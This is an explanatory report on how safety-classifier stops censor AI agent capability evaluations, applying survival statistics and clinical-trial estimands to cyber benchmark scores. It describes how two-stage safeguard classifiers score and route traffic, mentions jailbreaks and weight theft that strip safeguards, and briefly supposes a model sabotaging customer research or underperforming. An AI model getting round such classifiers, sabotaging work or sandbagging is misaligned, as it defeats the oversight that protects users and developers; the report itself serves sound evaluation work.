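# Estimating what an AI agent can do when safety classifiers stop its test runs

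## How safeguards stop an agent's run, and what censoring means

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in turns. In each turn, it runs a command or calls a tool, receives the result, and picks its next step. In a capability evaluation, an evaluator gives the agent tasks with checkable results and counts how often it succeeds. Developers use these evaluations to judge whether a model has become dangerous. Companies that sell access to the strongest agents now also run safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous use and cut it off. When a test task resembles dangerous use, these classifiers can cut off the test as well.

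ExploitBench is a benchmark of 41 recent security holes in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In a run, the agent receives a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that repairs it, and has 300 turns to build a working attack. The agent might compile the code, try some inputs and trigger a crash before a classifier flags the exchange at turn 27. The run then ends, and the evaluator has 26 turns of transcript but no result.

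Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for its AI models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench episodes, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic does not say whether the flags stopped those episodes or were only recorded. For an ordinary user, a flag would have ended the run or handed it to a weaker model. With the safeguards off, the same underlying model gained full control of the program on more than half of the 41 vulnerabilities.

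### From a flag to a stop

The cyber safeguard on Fable 5 has two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic by applying a simple formula to the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text). Anything the probe flags as suspicious then goes to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the two results together determine whether to block it. Anthropic modelled this on a system that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

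In their version, the probe computes a weighted sum of the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) and turns it into a probability that the exchange is harmful. It averages over recent tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. If the result is above a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The system ran for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Those rates are for a narrow weapons filter. The classifiers on Fable 5 are much broader, and Anthropic said they triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch.

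The training labels mark whole exchanges as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score every token before the exchange is complete. Naive training would lead it to flag the innocent opening of any conversation that later turns harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give more weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so that it can score a harmless opening as harmless. The probe is meant to flag an exchange only once harmful content appears.

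A flag can stop a run in several ways, and each affects the data differently. The classifier scores the prompt before the model answers, so it can block a request before there is any output, and an agent task that opens by asking for an attack may end at turn zero. A block can also occur mid-run, between turns or halfway through an answer, in which case the evaluator keeps the output produced before it. Alternatively, the system may pass the request to a weaker fallback model, which continues the run in place of the first model.

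Whether a flagged request to Fable 5 is blocked or passed to another model depends on where the request comes from. In Anthropic's apps, it goes automatically to the latest Opus model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and the user gets a notice. In the API, the request is blocked by default and the developer gets a refusal reason and a category, but developers can turn on the fallback. Two evaluators running identical tasks can therefore end up with one abandoned run and one finished run. The finished run is easier to misread because it ends in a proper success or failure, even though Fable 5 did only the first 26 turns and Opus 4.8 did the rest.

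The model can also refuse a request without a classifier being involved, because it has been trained to decline certain requests. It writes these refusals as ordinary output, so switching the classifiers off doesn't remove them. For part of its biology testing, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training that produces refusals. It still saw some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of tasks.

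### One set of weights, with and without classifiers

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released together on June 9, 2026, allow an unusually clean comparison because they share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable 5 is for general use and has added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model, and frontier AI development. Mythos 5 is for vetted partners and has the relevant classifiers removed.

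Readers cannot tell from the name Mythos 5 alone which classifiers were active in a given test. At launch, Anthropic described the model as having its safeguards lifted only "in some areas". Security partners got it without the cyber classifiers, while the planned programme for biologists would remove the biology and chemistry classifiers and keep the cyber ones. Anthropic ran its own cyber tests of Mythos 5 with all safeguards off.

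On cyber tasks, the same weights produce three different results depending on the safeguards. With safeguards off, the model captured an average of 10.75 of the 16 graded milestones in ExploitBench. With the fallback on, Anthropic judges its performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8, which captured 5.56. When Anthropic set Fable 5 to block flagged requests outright, the model made no progress on the company's cyber evaluations. The fallback result is partly an inference, because Anthropic published no ExploitBench score for Fable 5 and reasoned from how consistently the classifiers fire. The match may also be inexact because, in a run that switches models at turn 27, Opus 4.8 builds on a stronger model's work.

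The classifiers have since changed more often than the weights. US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend both models in June. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. It blocks the jailbreak (a technique for getting round safeguards) that prompted those controls in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing, and that the fallback model for these requests is now Claude Opus 5. Scores for "Fable 5" from June and late August therefore describe different systems, even though the name and weights are the same.

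Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out in September with new weights, and were again identical models behind a two-stage safeguard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a narrower cyber filter for these models. It allows searching for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks searching for them in compiled programs, and it raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch. Flagged cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8. The current versions came out in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on Fable and access to Mythos by application.

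Through all these versions, a flag has been weak evidence of danger. Anthropic sets its classifiers with a safety margin, so they also block some content that is very likely benign. Some stopped runs were close to a working attack and others were nowhere near one, and an evaluator can't tell which from the flag alone.

### Event times, censoring times and four patients

Medical statisticians have long experience with observation that breaks off early. Suppose researchers follow people with a serious illness to learn how long they live. For each patient, let *T* be the event time, here the number of months from enrolment to death. Let *C* be the censoring time, the month in which the researchers lose sight of the patient because the study closes or the patient leaves. They never see both. What they record is a pair:

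*Z* = min(*T*, *C*), and Δ = 1 if *T* ≤ *C*, otherwise Δ = 0.

*Z* is the smaller of the two times, and Δ indicates which came first. A patient with *Z* = 6 and Δ = 0 was alive at month 6, but what happened to them afterward is unknown. Statisticians call such a patient censored.

*T* is the turn at which an agent would complete the task if nothing interfered, or infinity if it never would. *C* is the turn at which a stop or a turn limit ends the observation. The agent's unsafeguarded capability within 300 turns is the probability that *T* ≤ 300.

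Take four invented patients, two of whom leave the study because they have become too ill to travel to the clinic.

| Patient | Dies in month (*T*) | Leaves in month (*C*) | Observed pair (*Z*, Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 4 | 3 | (3, 0) |
| Ben | 8 | 6 | (6, 0) |
| Cora | 16 | stays | (16, 1) |
| Dev | 20 | stays | (20, 1) |

Two of the four patients are alive after a year, but the researchers see no death before month 16. If they discard the two who left, they estimate one-year survival at 100%. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard tool for censored data, gives the same result. At each observed death, it multiplies the survival estimate by the share of patients still under observation who survive. This assumes that the patients who left had the same prospects as those who stayed, but Ada and Ben, the two who left, had worse prospects.

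If two places instead close at month 6 and the researchers draw lots among the four patients to decide who must leave, there are six possible pairs. Ada has already died in month 4, under observation, so drawing her name changes nothing. Kaplan–Meier puts one-year survival at 75% for three of the pairs, 37.5% for two and zero for one. Each estimate is poor, as expected with four patients, but the average over the six pairs is exactly 50%, the true figure.

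When patients leave a study at random, the estimate becomes less precise, which a larger study can fix. But if they leave because they are close to death, the estimate is biased, however large the study. Even with four thousand patients, estimated survival would still be 100% if those close to death always left first. This is called informative censoring, which means that the censoring is statistically related to the outcome that would have followed.

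The same table describes four agent runs if we read each month as ten turns and each death as a working exploit. Two runs would have succeeded at turns 40 and 80, but a classifier stops them at turns 30 and 60. The other two would have needed 160 and 200 turns. With a limit of 120 turns, the evaluator counts no successes in four runs, but the agent would have had two without the classifier. In both examples, the event looks rarer than it is because the cases closest to it leave early.

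The bias can also go the other way. A struggling agent may try one crude attack after another and trip the classifier sooner than an agent that works methodically towards its goal. The stopped runs are then the weaker ones, and assuming they would have succeeded as often as the rest overestimates the agent's ability. The direction of the bias has to be measured for each agent and classifier.

### Censoring, truncation and competing events

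Censoring is easy to confuse with two other ways of losing an outcome.

A censored case appears in the data, and we know the event had not happened up to a certain point. Ben is a censored case, and so is an agent run that a classifier blocks at turn 27, since we know the agent went 26 turns without success.

Truncation means that a case never enters the data. If a hospital registry enrols patients at their first visit, people who die before that visit are never recorded, and the registry makes the disease look milder than it is. The same problem arises in agent testing when the software opens a log entry only after the model has returned some output. A task that the classifier blocks at the prompt is then never logged, and the evaluator may not notice that it is missing. If the software logged the attempt with zero turns, the block would be ordinary censoring at *Z* = 0, which is much better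 because the evaluator would at least know how many such cases there are.

A competing event prevents the outcome from ever occurring. In a study of cancer relapse, a patient who dies in a car crash will not relapse, and it would be odd to ask when she would have. Similarly, an agent can no longer succeed once it has submitted a wrong answer on its only attempt or damaged its test environment beyond repair. These runs failed, and the evaluator isn't missing any information about them.

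A classifier stop counts as censoring when the goal is to estimate what the agent could do without safeguards, because the run might still have succeeded and the stop hides whether it would have. The same stop is a competing event when estimating what a user of the deployed product gets, because that user's attempt ends there.

### Turn limits and flags

Nearly every agent test also stops runs that reach a fixed budget. An ExploitBench run ends at turn 300, however close the agent is to success. Statisticians call this administrative censoring. The researchers fix *C* in advance, and nothing that happens in the run can change it. An evaluator who wants to know how often the agent succeeds within 300 turns loses no data to this limit. Data are missing for success within 1,000 turns, but the runs still unfinished at turn 300 are a representative sample of runs that last that long.

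Whether and when a run is flagged depends on the agent's ability, because the classifier's input is the agent's work. For example, the rules for Fable 5.1 allow a search for vulnerabilities in source code but block the offensive steps that follow. An agent that never finds a vulnerability can keep searching until its turns run out, while one that finds a vulnerability and starts the attack is blocked. A more capable agent reaches that point sooner. The training method of Cunningham and colleagues also links flags to the agent's progress, since it produces a probe that fires when the harmful content appears.

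The published ExploitBench figures don't show how strong this dependence is. A classifier that flagged one turn in 27 at random would also stop runs after an average of 27 turns. Those stops would not introduce bias, but they would leave very few long runs to learn from. Distinguishing random flagging from flagging that depends on what the agent is doing requires turn-by-turn records of what the agent had achieved at each flag.

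*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) gives the clearest statement of the line between limits and flags in work on agents, although it addresses a related problem. It covers how to grade an agent that reports, at each step, its probability of eventual success. Some runs end before anyone learns whether the agent was right, so the paper has to specify which endings its method can handle. Its time variable differs slightly from the one above. *T* is the step at which the outcome is settled, and a separate variable *Y* records whether that outcome was success or failure.

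They make two assumptions. First, for a given task, the step at which the outcome would be settled is independent of the step at which the run is cut off. Second, given everything in the transcript up to the cut-off, the fact that the run was cut off adds no information about whether it would have succeeded. They think fixed step and compute budgets satisfy both assumptions, but a monitor that stops a run because it appears likely to fail does not.

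When runs are measured in turns, a cut-off set by a compute budget may not be independent of how the run was going. An agent that writes long, rambling turns uses up a fixed budget in fewer turns than a terse one, and rambling may well go with failure. A limit on the number of turns avoids this problem.

Raghu and colleagues applied the distinction between administrative and informative censoring in an experiment on WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a described product. Of 500 runs by the open model Gemma 4 31B, 163 finished, 145 hit the step limit, and 192 broke off because the test software could not parse the agent's output. The researchers kept the step-limit runs as administrative censoring. They excluded the parse errors as informative, reasoning that malformed output comes from the agent itself and is plausibly associated with failure at the task.

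The classification is sound, but excluding the runs with parse errors does not correct the bias. It removes 38% of the runs, and the remaining 308 represent only the occasions when the agent kept to the format. Raghu and colleagues themselves say that such cases need methods built for informative censoring. For someone who wants to know how this agent performs in this software, the parse errors are failures rather than censored runs.

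Even the step limit was harmless only because the analysis included the runs that hit it. Those runs lasted 30.0 steps on average, against 9.88 for completed runs, which is consistent with harder tasks using up the step budget. Discarding every unfinished run would leave only the easier part of the benchmark.

Raghu and colleagues hold that monitor-driven stops satisfy neither of their assumptions. Safety classifiers do seem to violate the timing assumption, but whether they violate the transcript assumption is less clear. A classifier receives the same conversation that the evaluator has on file. If its verdict depends only on that conversation, two runs with identical transcripts have the same prospects, whether or not one of them is then flagged. The completed runs that most resemble a stopped run, if there are any, are then evidence of how it would have gone. This reasoning is weakest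 for the last turn, because when a classifier blocks an answer partway through, the evaluator may never receive the text that triggered the block, and the agent may have made progress in that turn.

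## Choosing what to estimate: five ways to count a stopped run

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, ran Fable 5.1 through its benchmarks when the model came out on September 1, 2026. One of them, SRE Bench, tests reverse engineering. The agent receives a compiled program without its source code and has to work out what the program does. *SRE Bench* (Vals AI, 2026) describes 262 tasks built from 19 programs that experts wrote for the purpose, including games, network protocols and imitation malware. Each task has six parts, and the agent must complete all six to solve it.

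When the classifiers on Fable 5.1 stepped in, Vals AI had Claude Opus 5 or Claude Opus 4.8 take over. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that these fallback models helped on 195 of the 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% (60 tasks solved) with the fallback models' work included, and 10.69% (28 tasks) with the 195 counted as failures. Excluding the 195 would give 28 of 67, or 41.8%. All three figures describe the same runs, yet the highest is nearly four times the lowest. Which one an evaluator should use depends on what the score is meant to estimate.

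### Naming the quantity first

Drug trials have the same problem. Some patients stop taking the drug, add a second one, or die before the final measurement, and the trial's result depends on how statisticians account for them. Regulators agreed on a framework for this in ICH's guideline *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (E9(R1), 2019). ICH is the international council that harmonises technical requirements for medicines.

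Under the framework, researchers first define the estimand, the exact quantity they want to know. They then choose a method for estimating it, and afterwards check how much the answer depends on the method's assumptions. ICH warns against choosing a question to suit the available data and methods.

An estimand specifies the treatment, the population, the variable measured on each patient, and the summary across patients. For SRE Bench, the treatment is the whole system under test, including the model, its safeguards, the software that runs the agent, and the budget. The population is the 262 tasks, the variable is whether the agent solves a task, and the summary is the share solved. The estimand also has to cover intercurrent events, which are events after the start of treatment that change what a measurement means or whether it exists.

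ICH separates intercurrent events from missing data. A cancer patient who switches drugs has had an intercurrent event. If the trial closes before researchers can observe a patient's outcome, that outcome is missing. ICH doesn't regard intercurrent events as defects of a trial, because patients switch drugs in ordinary care too. Classifier stops resemble intercurrent events because Fable 5.1's paying customers encounter them too, whereas a log lost in a test server crash is missing data. An evaluator can also treat different stops differently, for example by scoring cyber flags one way and biology flags another, if the logs record the reason for each stop.

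### The five strategies on one set of runs

ICH lists five strategies for intercurrent events. Under the treatment policy strategy, researchers use the final measurement whether or not the event occurred, even if a patient added a second drug. The equivalent for agents is to count whatever the fallback achieves, which gives Fable 5.1 its 22.90%. This is the safeguarded outcome for a customer who has turned on the fallback.

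An evaluator who uses this strategy needs to describe the fallback exactly, not just report "fallback on", because details of the handover can change the result. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier cuts off a streamed answer (one the developer receives as the model writes it), the fallback model continues from the partial text. Without streaming, it starts the answer again without seeing that text. Later turns in the conversation then go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, although the API may try the original model again at any time. If the fallback model is overloaded, the refusal stands.

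Evaluators can also pick a strategy without noticing. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, the strategy depends on one setting. According to the institute's documentation, Inspect records the refusal unless the evaluator has named a fallback model, in which case the evaluator gets that model's answers.

The composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome. If a patient gives up a drug because of its side effects, researchers count the treatment as having failed. For agents, a stopped run counts as a failure, which gives Fable 5.1 a score of 10.69%. A developer would get a similar result from the API's default setting, which blocks flagged requests, if their software gives up at the first refusal. ICH notes that the treatment policy strategy cannot be used for deaths, because there is nothing to measure afterwards, and points to the composite strategy instead.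 An evaluator likewise has nothing to measure after a block without a fallback.

The composite score is a seriously flawed measure of ability because it treats all 195 stopped tasks alike, whether Fable 5.1 was one command from the solution or had made no progress. The score can also fall as a model improves, if the better model more often reaches the steps that trigger the classifier.

ICH's while on treatment strategy uses only what happened before the event. In a study of pain relief for terminally ill patients, researchers can measure symptoms for as long as each patient lives. An evaluator can likewise credit an agent with its progress up to the stop. Each SRE Bench task has six parts, which would allow partial credit, but Vals AI does not report how many parts Fable 5.1 had completed before each handover. ExploitBench's 16 milestones would also suit this strategy.

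To use this method, the evaluator has to keep the interrupted work. Anthropic advises developers to discard the partial output of a refused request, which makes sense in a product but loses evidence in a test. ICH also calls for particular care when the event differs between the treatments being compared, and for publishing how long patients went before it occurred. Suppose one agent reaches the fifth milestone at turn 10 and another reaches it at turn 250, and a classifier stops each one there. Both get the same credit, although the faster agent might have done much more with its remaining turns.

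A hypothetical strategy uses the value that the variable would have taken if the event had not occurred. For agents, this is the unsafeguarded capability, and none of the three scores estimates it. Let *h* be the number of the 195 stopped tasks that Fable 5.1 would have solved without interruption. Its unsafeguarded score is then

(28 + *h*) / 262.

Without further assumptions, *h* could be anything from 0 to 195. The fallback models, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, solved 32 of those tasks, but *h* need not be 32. Fable 5.1 is stronger than both, so it might have solved many tasks that they failed. The fallback models may also have completed some tasks by building on work that Fable 5.1 had already done.

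The principal stratum strategy restricts the estimate to part of the population. In a drug trial, researchers might estimate how well the drug works among patients who can tolerate it. For an agent, the estimate covers only tasks on which the safeguards would never intervene. This suits a customer whose work lies well outside the blocked categories, and it can also help in comparing models.

| Strategy | How a stopped run counts | Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench |
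|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | As whatever the fallback achieves | 60 of 262 (22.90%) |
| Composite | As a failure | 28 of 262 (10.69%) |
| While on treatment | As the progress made before the stop | Not published |
| Hypothetical | As the result it would have had with no stop | (28 + *h*) of 262, *h* unknown |
| Principal stratum | Not at all, and neither does any other run on a task that could be stopped | Unknown |

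### What happens when stopped runs are dropped

The remaining figure, 41.8%, comes from dropping the stopped runs. ICH explicitly distinguishes this from a principal stratum result, which looks similar. A principal stratum consists of patients who *would* not have the event, rather than those who happened not to have it in a particular trial. Vals AI's 67 tasks are the ones that had no fallback in the runs it scored, and the classifier might stop some of them on another attempt.

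An invented benchmark of 100 tasks, with one run on each, shows how much the quantities can differ. On 40 tasks the classifier never fires, and the agent solves 12 of them. On each of the other 60, the agent has a 50% chance of finding a way to solve the task. If it finds one, the classifier stops the run, which would otherwise have succeeded. If not, the run fails without a flag. On average, 30 of these 60 runs are stopped and 30 fail without a flag.

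If the evaluator drops the stopped runs, 70 runs remain with 12 successes, or 17%. This differs from the composite score (12%), the principal stratum score (12 of 40, or 30%), and the share of tasks the agent would have solved without the classifier (42 of 100, or 42%). Dropping the stopped runs would give the unsafeguarded capability only if the agent would have solved the stopped tasks at the same rate as the others, and informative censoring breaks that assumption.

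One real example is SRE Bench, which Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*. They score only the runs that produced a gradable result, leaving out refusals and runs that outgrew the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra solved 149 of its 181 gradable tasks, or 82.3%. Over all 262 tasks, its score would be 56.9%. They caution that their scores are not success rates for the whole benchmark.

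Leaving out refusals removed the area where GPT-6-Astra was weakest. None of its runs on games or firmware produced a gradable result, so the 82.3% comes entirely from network protocols, file formats and malware. In a separate evaluation with its cyber safeguards off, it succeeded in about 68% of its attempts at games, compared with at least 88% in each of those three domains.

For Fable 5.1, Spence and colleagues report 60 solved out of 223 gradable tasks, or 26.9%. The 60 matches Vals AI's count, and Vals AI co-developed the benchmark, so these are probably the same runs. If so, at least 156 of the 223 tasks involved fallback models. The 26.9% would then be another mixture, which includes the fallback models' successes but leaves out runs that ended without a gradable result.

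### When a stop counts as censoring

Whether a stop counts as censoring or as part of the result depends on the estimand. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, explain this for medical studies with competing events. Their example is a trial of oestrogen therapy for prostate cancer. The researchers want to know whether the drug prevents deaths from the cancer, but some patients die of heart disease first.

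We can estimate the risk of dying of prostate cancer under a given treatment either with heart deaths occurring as they normally would or as if something had eliminated them. Comparing the drug with a placebo on the first risk gives the drug's total effect. Comparing them on the second gives a controlled direct effect, which excludes any effect the drug has through heart deaths.

Applied to agents, let *Y*(*a*) be 1 if model *a* succeeds at a task with its safeguards working normally, and let *Y*(*a*, no stop) be 1 if it succeeds when nothing can stop it. The effects of replacing an old model with a new one are:

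Total effect = Pr[*Y*(new) = 1] − Pr[*Y*(old) = 1]

Direct effect = Pr[*Y*(new, no stop) = 1] − Pr[*Y*(old, no stop) = 1]

Young and colleagues define a censoring event as one that leaves all later outcomes of interest unknown. A block without a fallback therefore censors *Y*(*a*, no stop) but not *Y*(*a*), which is 0. With a fallback, the run can still succeed after the stop, so the stop isn't strictly a competing event. The evaluator observes the safeguarded outcome but not what the original model would have done.

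The total effect can mislead. In their extreme example, a drug immediately kills every patient by causing heart disease. No one who takes it dies of prostate cancer, so its total effect on prostate cancer deaths is protective. They suggest also reporting the drug's effect on heart disease deaths, which would make the problem obvious.

SRE Bench has a milder version of this. With stops counted as failures, Fable 5.1 solved 28 tasks. Opus 5, one of its fallback models, solved 32 in the tests by Spence and colleagues, with its own safeguards on. A developer who moved from Opus 5 to a Fable 5.1 that blocks flagged requests might therefore solve fewer of these tasks. That total effect is real, but it doesn't show that Opus 5 is the better reverse engineer. Publishing the share of tasks with a stop, 74% for Fable 5.1, helps readers avoid that conclusion.

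Direct effects are also harder to estimate. In a randomised trial that keeps track of every patient, researchers can estimate the total effect directly from the results. To estimate the direct effect, they must assume that each patient's recorded history captures everything linking the competing event to the later outcome, which resembles the transcript assumption of Raghu and colleagues. Some patients of every relevant kind must also avoid the competing event, which is the positivity condition. By contrast, an evaluator who wants the safeguarded outcome can run the deployed system and count the results.

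### Whether "no safeguards" describes anything real

Some statisticians distrust hypothetical estimands because they can describe a world that could never exist. Young and colleagues share part of this worry. They argue that a direct effect is well defined only if the competing event can be eliminated in a well-defined way, and it is hard to imagine a study that eliminates death. Discharge from hospital is an intermediate case. In a study of hospital-acquired infections, doctors could keep some patients in longer but would not keep every patient who had recovered. ICH similarly sees limited interest in how patients who stopped a drug because of side effects would have fared if they had stayed on it.

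DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) makes a related objection about AI models. It argues that a score taken without classifiers describes a version of Fable 5 that the public cannot access. That is a good reason not to advertise such a score to customers. But that version still exists, and some decisions about risk concern what the model could do if someone got past the safeguards.

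Unlike death, a classifier can be turned off. Spence and colleagues report an evaluation of Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, with the cyber safeguards off. It succeeded in 53.3% of its attempts at SRE Bench, and in 53.9% when the prompt included a sentence on how the malware tasks are graded. Both figures are well above all three scores for Fable 5.1.

They still do not give the missing value of (28 + *h*) / 262. Mythos 5.1 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software, with no budget limit. In the public tests, each model ran in a simpler program called mini-SWE-agent, with at most 500 steps and six hours per task. Those differences may explain part of the gap.

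The results on protected programs suggest that the fallback accounts for much of it. Half of the benchmark's tasks use versions of the programs with added defences against analysis, such as encrypted code. For programs compiled one way, Fable 5.1 averaged 5.33 of the six parts without the defences and 0.32 with them, close to Opus 5's average of 0.33 on the defended versions. Mythos 5.1 fully solved 53.9% of its attempts at undefended programs and between 50% and 53% for each type of defence. This makes it more likely that the classifiers handed most of the defended programs to the fallback models than that the defences defeated the underlying model, since that should have lowered Mythos 5.1's scores too. Tighter budgets may also have lowered Fable 5.1's scores on these longer tasks.

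The evaluator still has to define "no safeguards". ICH gives the example of an ambiguous phrase, "if the patient does not take additional medication", which might mean that the medication is unavailable or that the patient turns out not to need it. "If Fable 5.1 is not stopped" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the classifiers are off, or that the agent happens to work in a way that never triggers them. The two readings can give very different scores, because an agent that avoids every flagged technique may be much less able than one that is free to use them.

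The evaluator should also say which classifiers are off and whether the model keeps its refusal training, because each combination defines a different quantity to estimate. A complete definition for SRE Bench might be: the share of the 262 tasks that Fable 5.1 itself would solve in mini-SWE-agent, within 500 steps and six hours, with all classifiers off and refusal training unchanged.

### What evaluators chose for Fable 5

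Independent evaluators first faced these choices in June 2026. They could not measure the unsafeguarded capability directly, because Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 to the public.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models on a combined index of ten tests, used the treatment policy strategy. It ran Fable 5 before launch with Opus 4.8 as the fallback and counted the fallback's answers in the score. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5 first with 64.9 points and disclosed that the fallback was used on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the fallback rate was 9%, and Fable 5 finished more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions for both models, so nearly all of that lead must come from the other 91%. On those questions alone, the lead would be closer to 8 points, so the blended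 score slightly understates the gap between the two models.

Vals AI also ran Fable 5 with the fallback on. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the API had refused a high share of requests, especially on biology and cybersecurity. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the company published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. The two sets show that an average over many tests can hide a large effect in the few areas that the classifiers cover. The overall Vals Index was 75.14% under treatment policy and 74.92% under the composite strategy, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

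Vals AI kept this practice for Fable 5.1, and on most tests the two scores were again close. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line work, a fallback model helped on 23 of 267 tasks. Counting those as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%. That is a drop of 16 tasks, so about 70% of the fallback-assisted tasks succeeded, against 86% of the rest. On SRE Bench, the corresponding rates were 16% and 42%. The flagged tasks may have been harder, so these comparisons don't isolate the quality of the fallback models.

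Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, separated the "untouched" tasks, which Fable 5 finished alone, from those in which Opus 4.8 took part. It compared models on the untouched tasks as well as on the whole set. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the untouched tasks, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Comparing models on the same tasks is fairer than comparing one model's untouched tasks with another's full set. But Fable 5's stops determined which tasks were included, so the comparison provides little evidence about the work that the classifiers block.

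On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild well-known programs from their compiled versions, Fable 5's fallback rate was 100%. The composite score is therefore zero by definition, and an evaluator who dropped the stopped runs would have none left. A treatment policy score could still be calculated, but it would mostly measure Opus 4.8.

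## Which quantity each risk decision needs

Fable 5's composite score of zero on ProgramBench matters to a customer who wants to rebuild a compiled program and has no fallback. It is useless to the people guarding the model's weights, because a thief could run those weights without classifiers. Besides the unsafeguarded capability and the safeguarded outcome, risk decisions draw on the outcome under attack, which is how often a user who tries to defeat the safeguards gets a successful result.

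### Decisions about the model itself

Many large developers have safety policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers 12 such policies and finds that, under most of them, developers compare evaluation results with the thresholds. Whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on what it can do, so this decision needs the unsafeguarded capability.

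A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. As a harmless substitute for weapons work, Anthropic asked six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, to spend 16 hours with Mythos 5 planning how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist outperformed all three pairs with one. No other single test gave stronger evidence of this ability, but Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold. If the biologists had used Fable 5, its classifiers might have passed much of the planning to Opus 4.8, and the exercise would have revealed little about the stronger model.

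Some thresholds also depend on how people use a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one for misaligned systems, meaning systems that might pursue harmful aims of their own. This threshold combines the model's abilities with how heavily people rely on it and what sensitive assets it can reach, so a benchmark score alone can't show whether a model meets it.

Decisions about weight security also depend on the unsafeguarded capability. A thief can leave out the classifiers and retrain the model to stop refusing, so the best measure comes from testing a helpful-only version. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. The classifiers on Fable 5 do not reduce that risk.

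A company's staff may use a model through tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. Decisions about internal use therefore depend on the unsafeguarded capability, unless the company applies the same classifiers internally. They also depend on what the model tends to do unprompted, which none of the three quantities measures. Sometimes internal use is the best evidence of what a model can do. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not yet automate its AI research, mainly because staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them.

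Tracking how fast the underlying models are improving also requires an estimate of unsafeguarded capability, because safeguarded scores can change when the safeguards do. The August change to Fable 5's biology safeguards, for example, could have raised a safeguarded biology score sharply with no change to the weights. A series of safeguarded scores can still show how much ability the public has been able to use, provided each score is reported with its date and a description of the safeguards.

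### Decisions about access

A developer deciding on general release has to expect some users to attack the safeguards, so the main quantity it needs is the outcome under attack. It also needs the unsafeguarded capability, which indicates how much harm the agent could do if someone bypasses the safeguards entirely.

Some risks of releasing a model involve no attacker. For example, the model might sabotage a customer's research on its own initiative. Assessing these risks requires measuring the system with its safeguards on, because that is what customers run. When Anthropic assesses such risks, it therefore treats Fable 5's behaviour as a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's.

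Under trusted access, a developer lifts some safeguards for users it has vetted. To assess the risk, the developer needs to know the model's unsafeguarded capability in areas where the classifiers are off, and the outcome under attack in areas where they stay on. For the planned biology programme on Mythos 5, it needs the unsafeguarded capability for biology and the outcome under attack for cyber. Vetting should reduce the number of malicious users, but it does not lower the success rate of a malicious user who passes it, or of an intruder who takes over a partner's account.

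A buyer needs to know the safeguarded outcome on its own kind of work, measured with the fallback configured as it will be in use. The cyber classifiers may be the deciding factor for a security firm, but a company that writes accounting software can probably ignore them.

| Decision | Quantity it needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring a capability threshold crossed | Unsafeguarded capability | The threshold describes what the model can do |
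| Securing weights against theft | Unsafeguarded capability, preferably of a helpful-only version | A thief can remove classifiers and refusals |
| Internal use | Unsafeguarded capability, if staff work without the classifiers | Internal tools may have fewer restrictions |
| General release | Outcome under attack, with unsafeguarded capability as the worst case | Some users will try to defeat the safeguards |
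| Trusted access | Unsafeguarded capability where safeguards are off, outcome under attack where they are on | Each partner faces a different set of classifiers |
| Choosing a model to buy | Safeguarded outcome | The buyer gets the whole system |
| Tracking progress over time | Unsafeguarded capability | Classifier updates change the other two quantities |

### Counting the same safeguards twice

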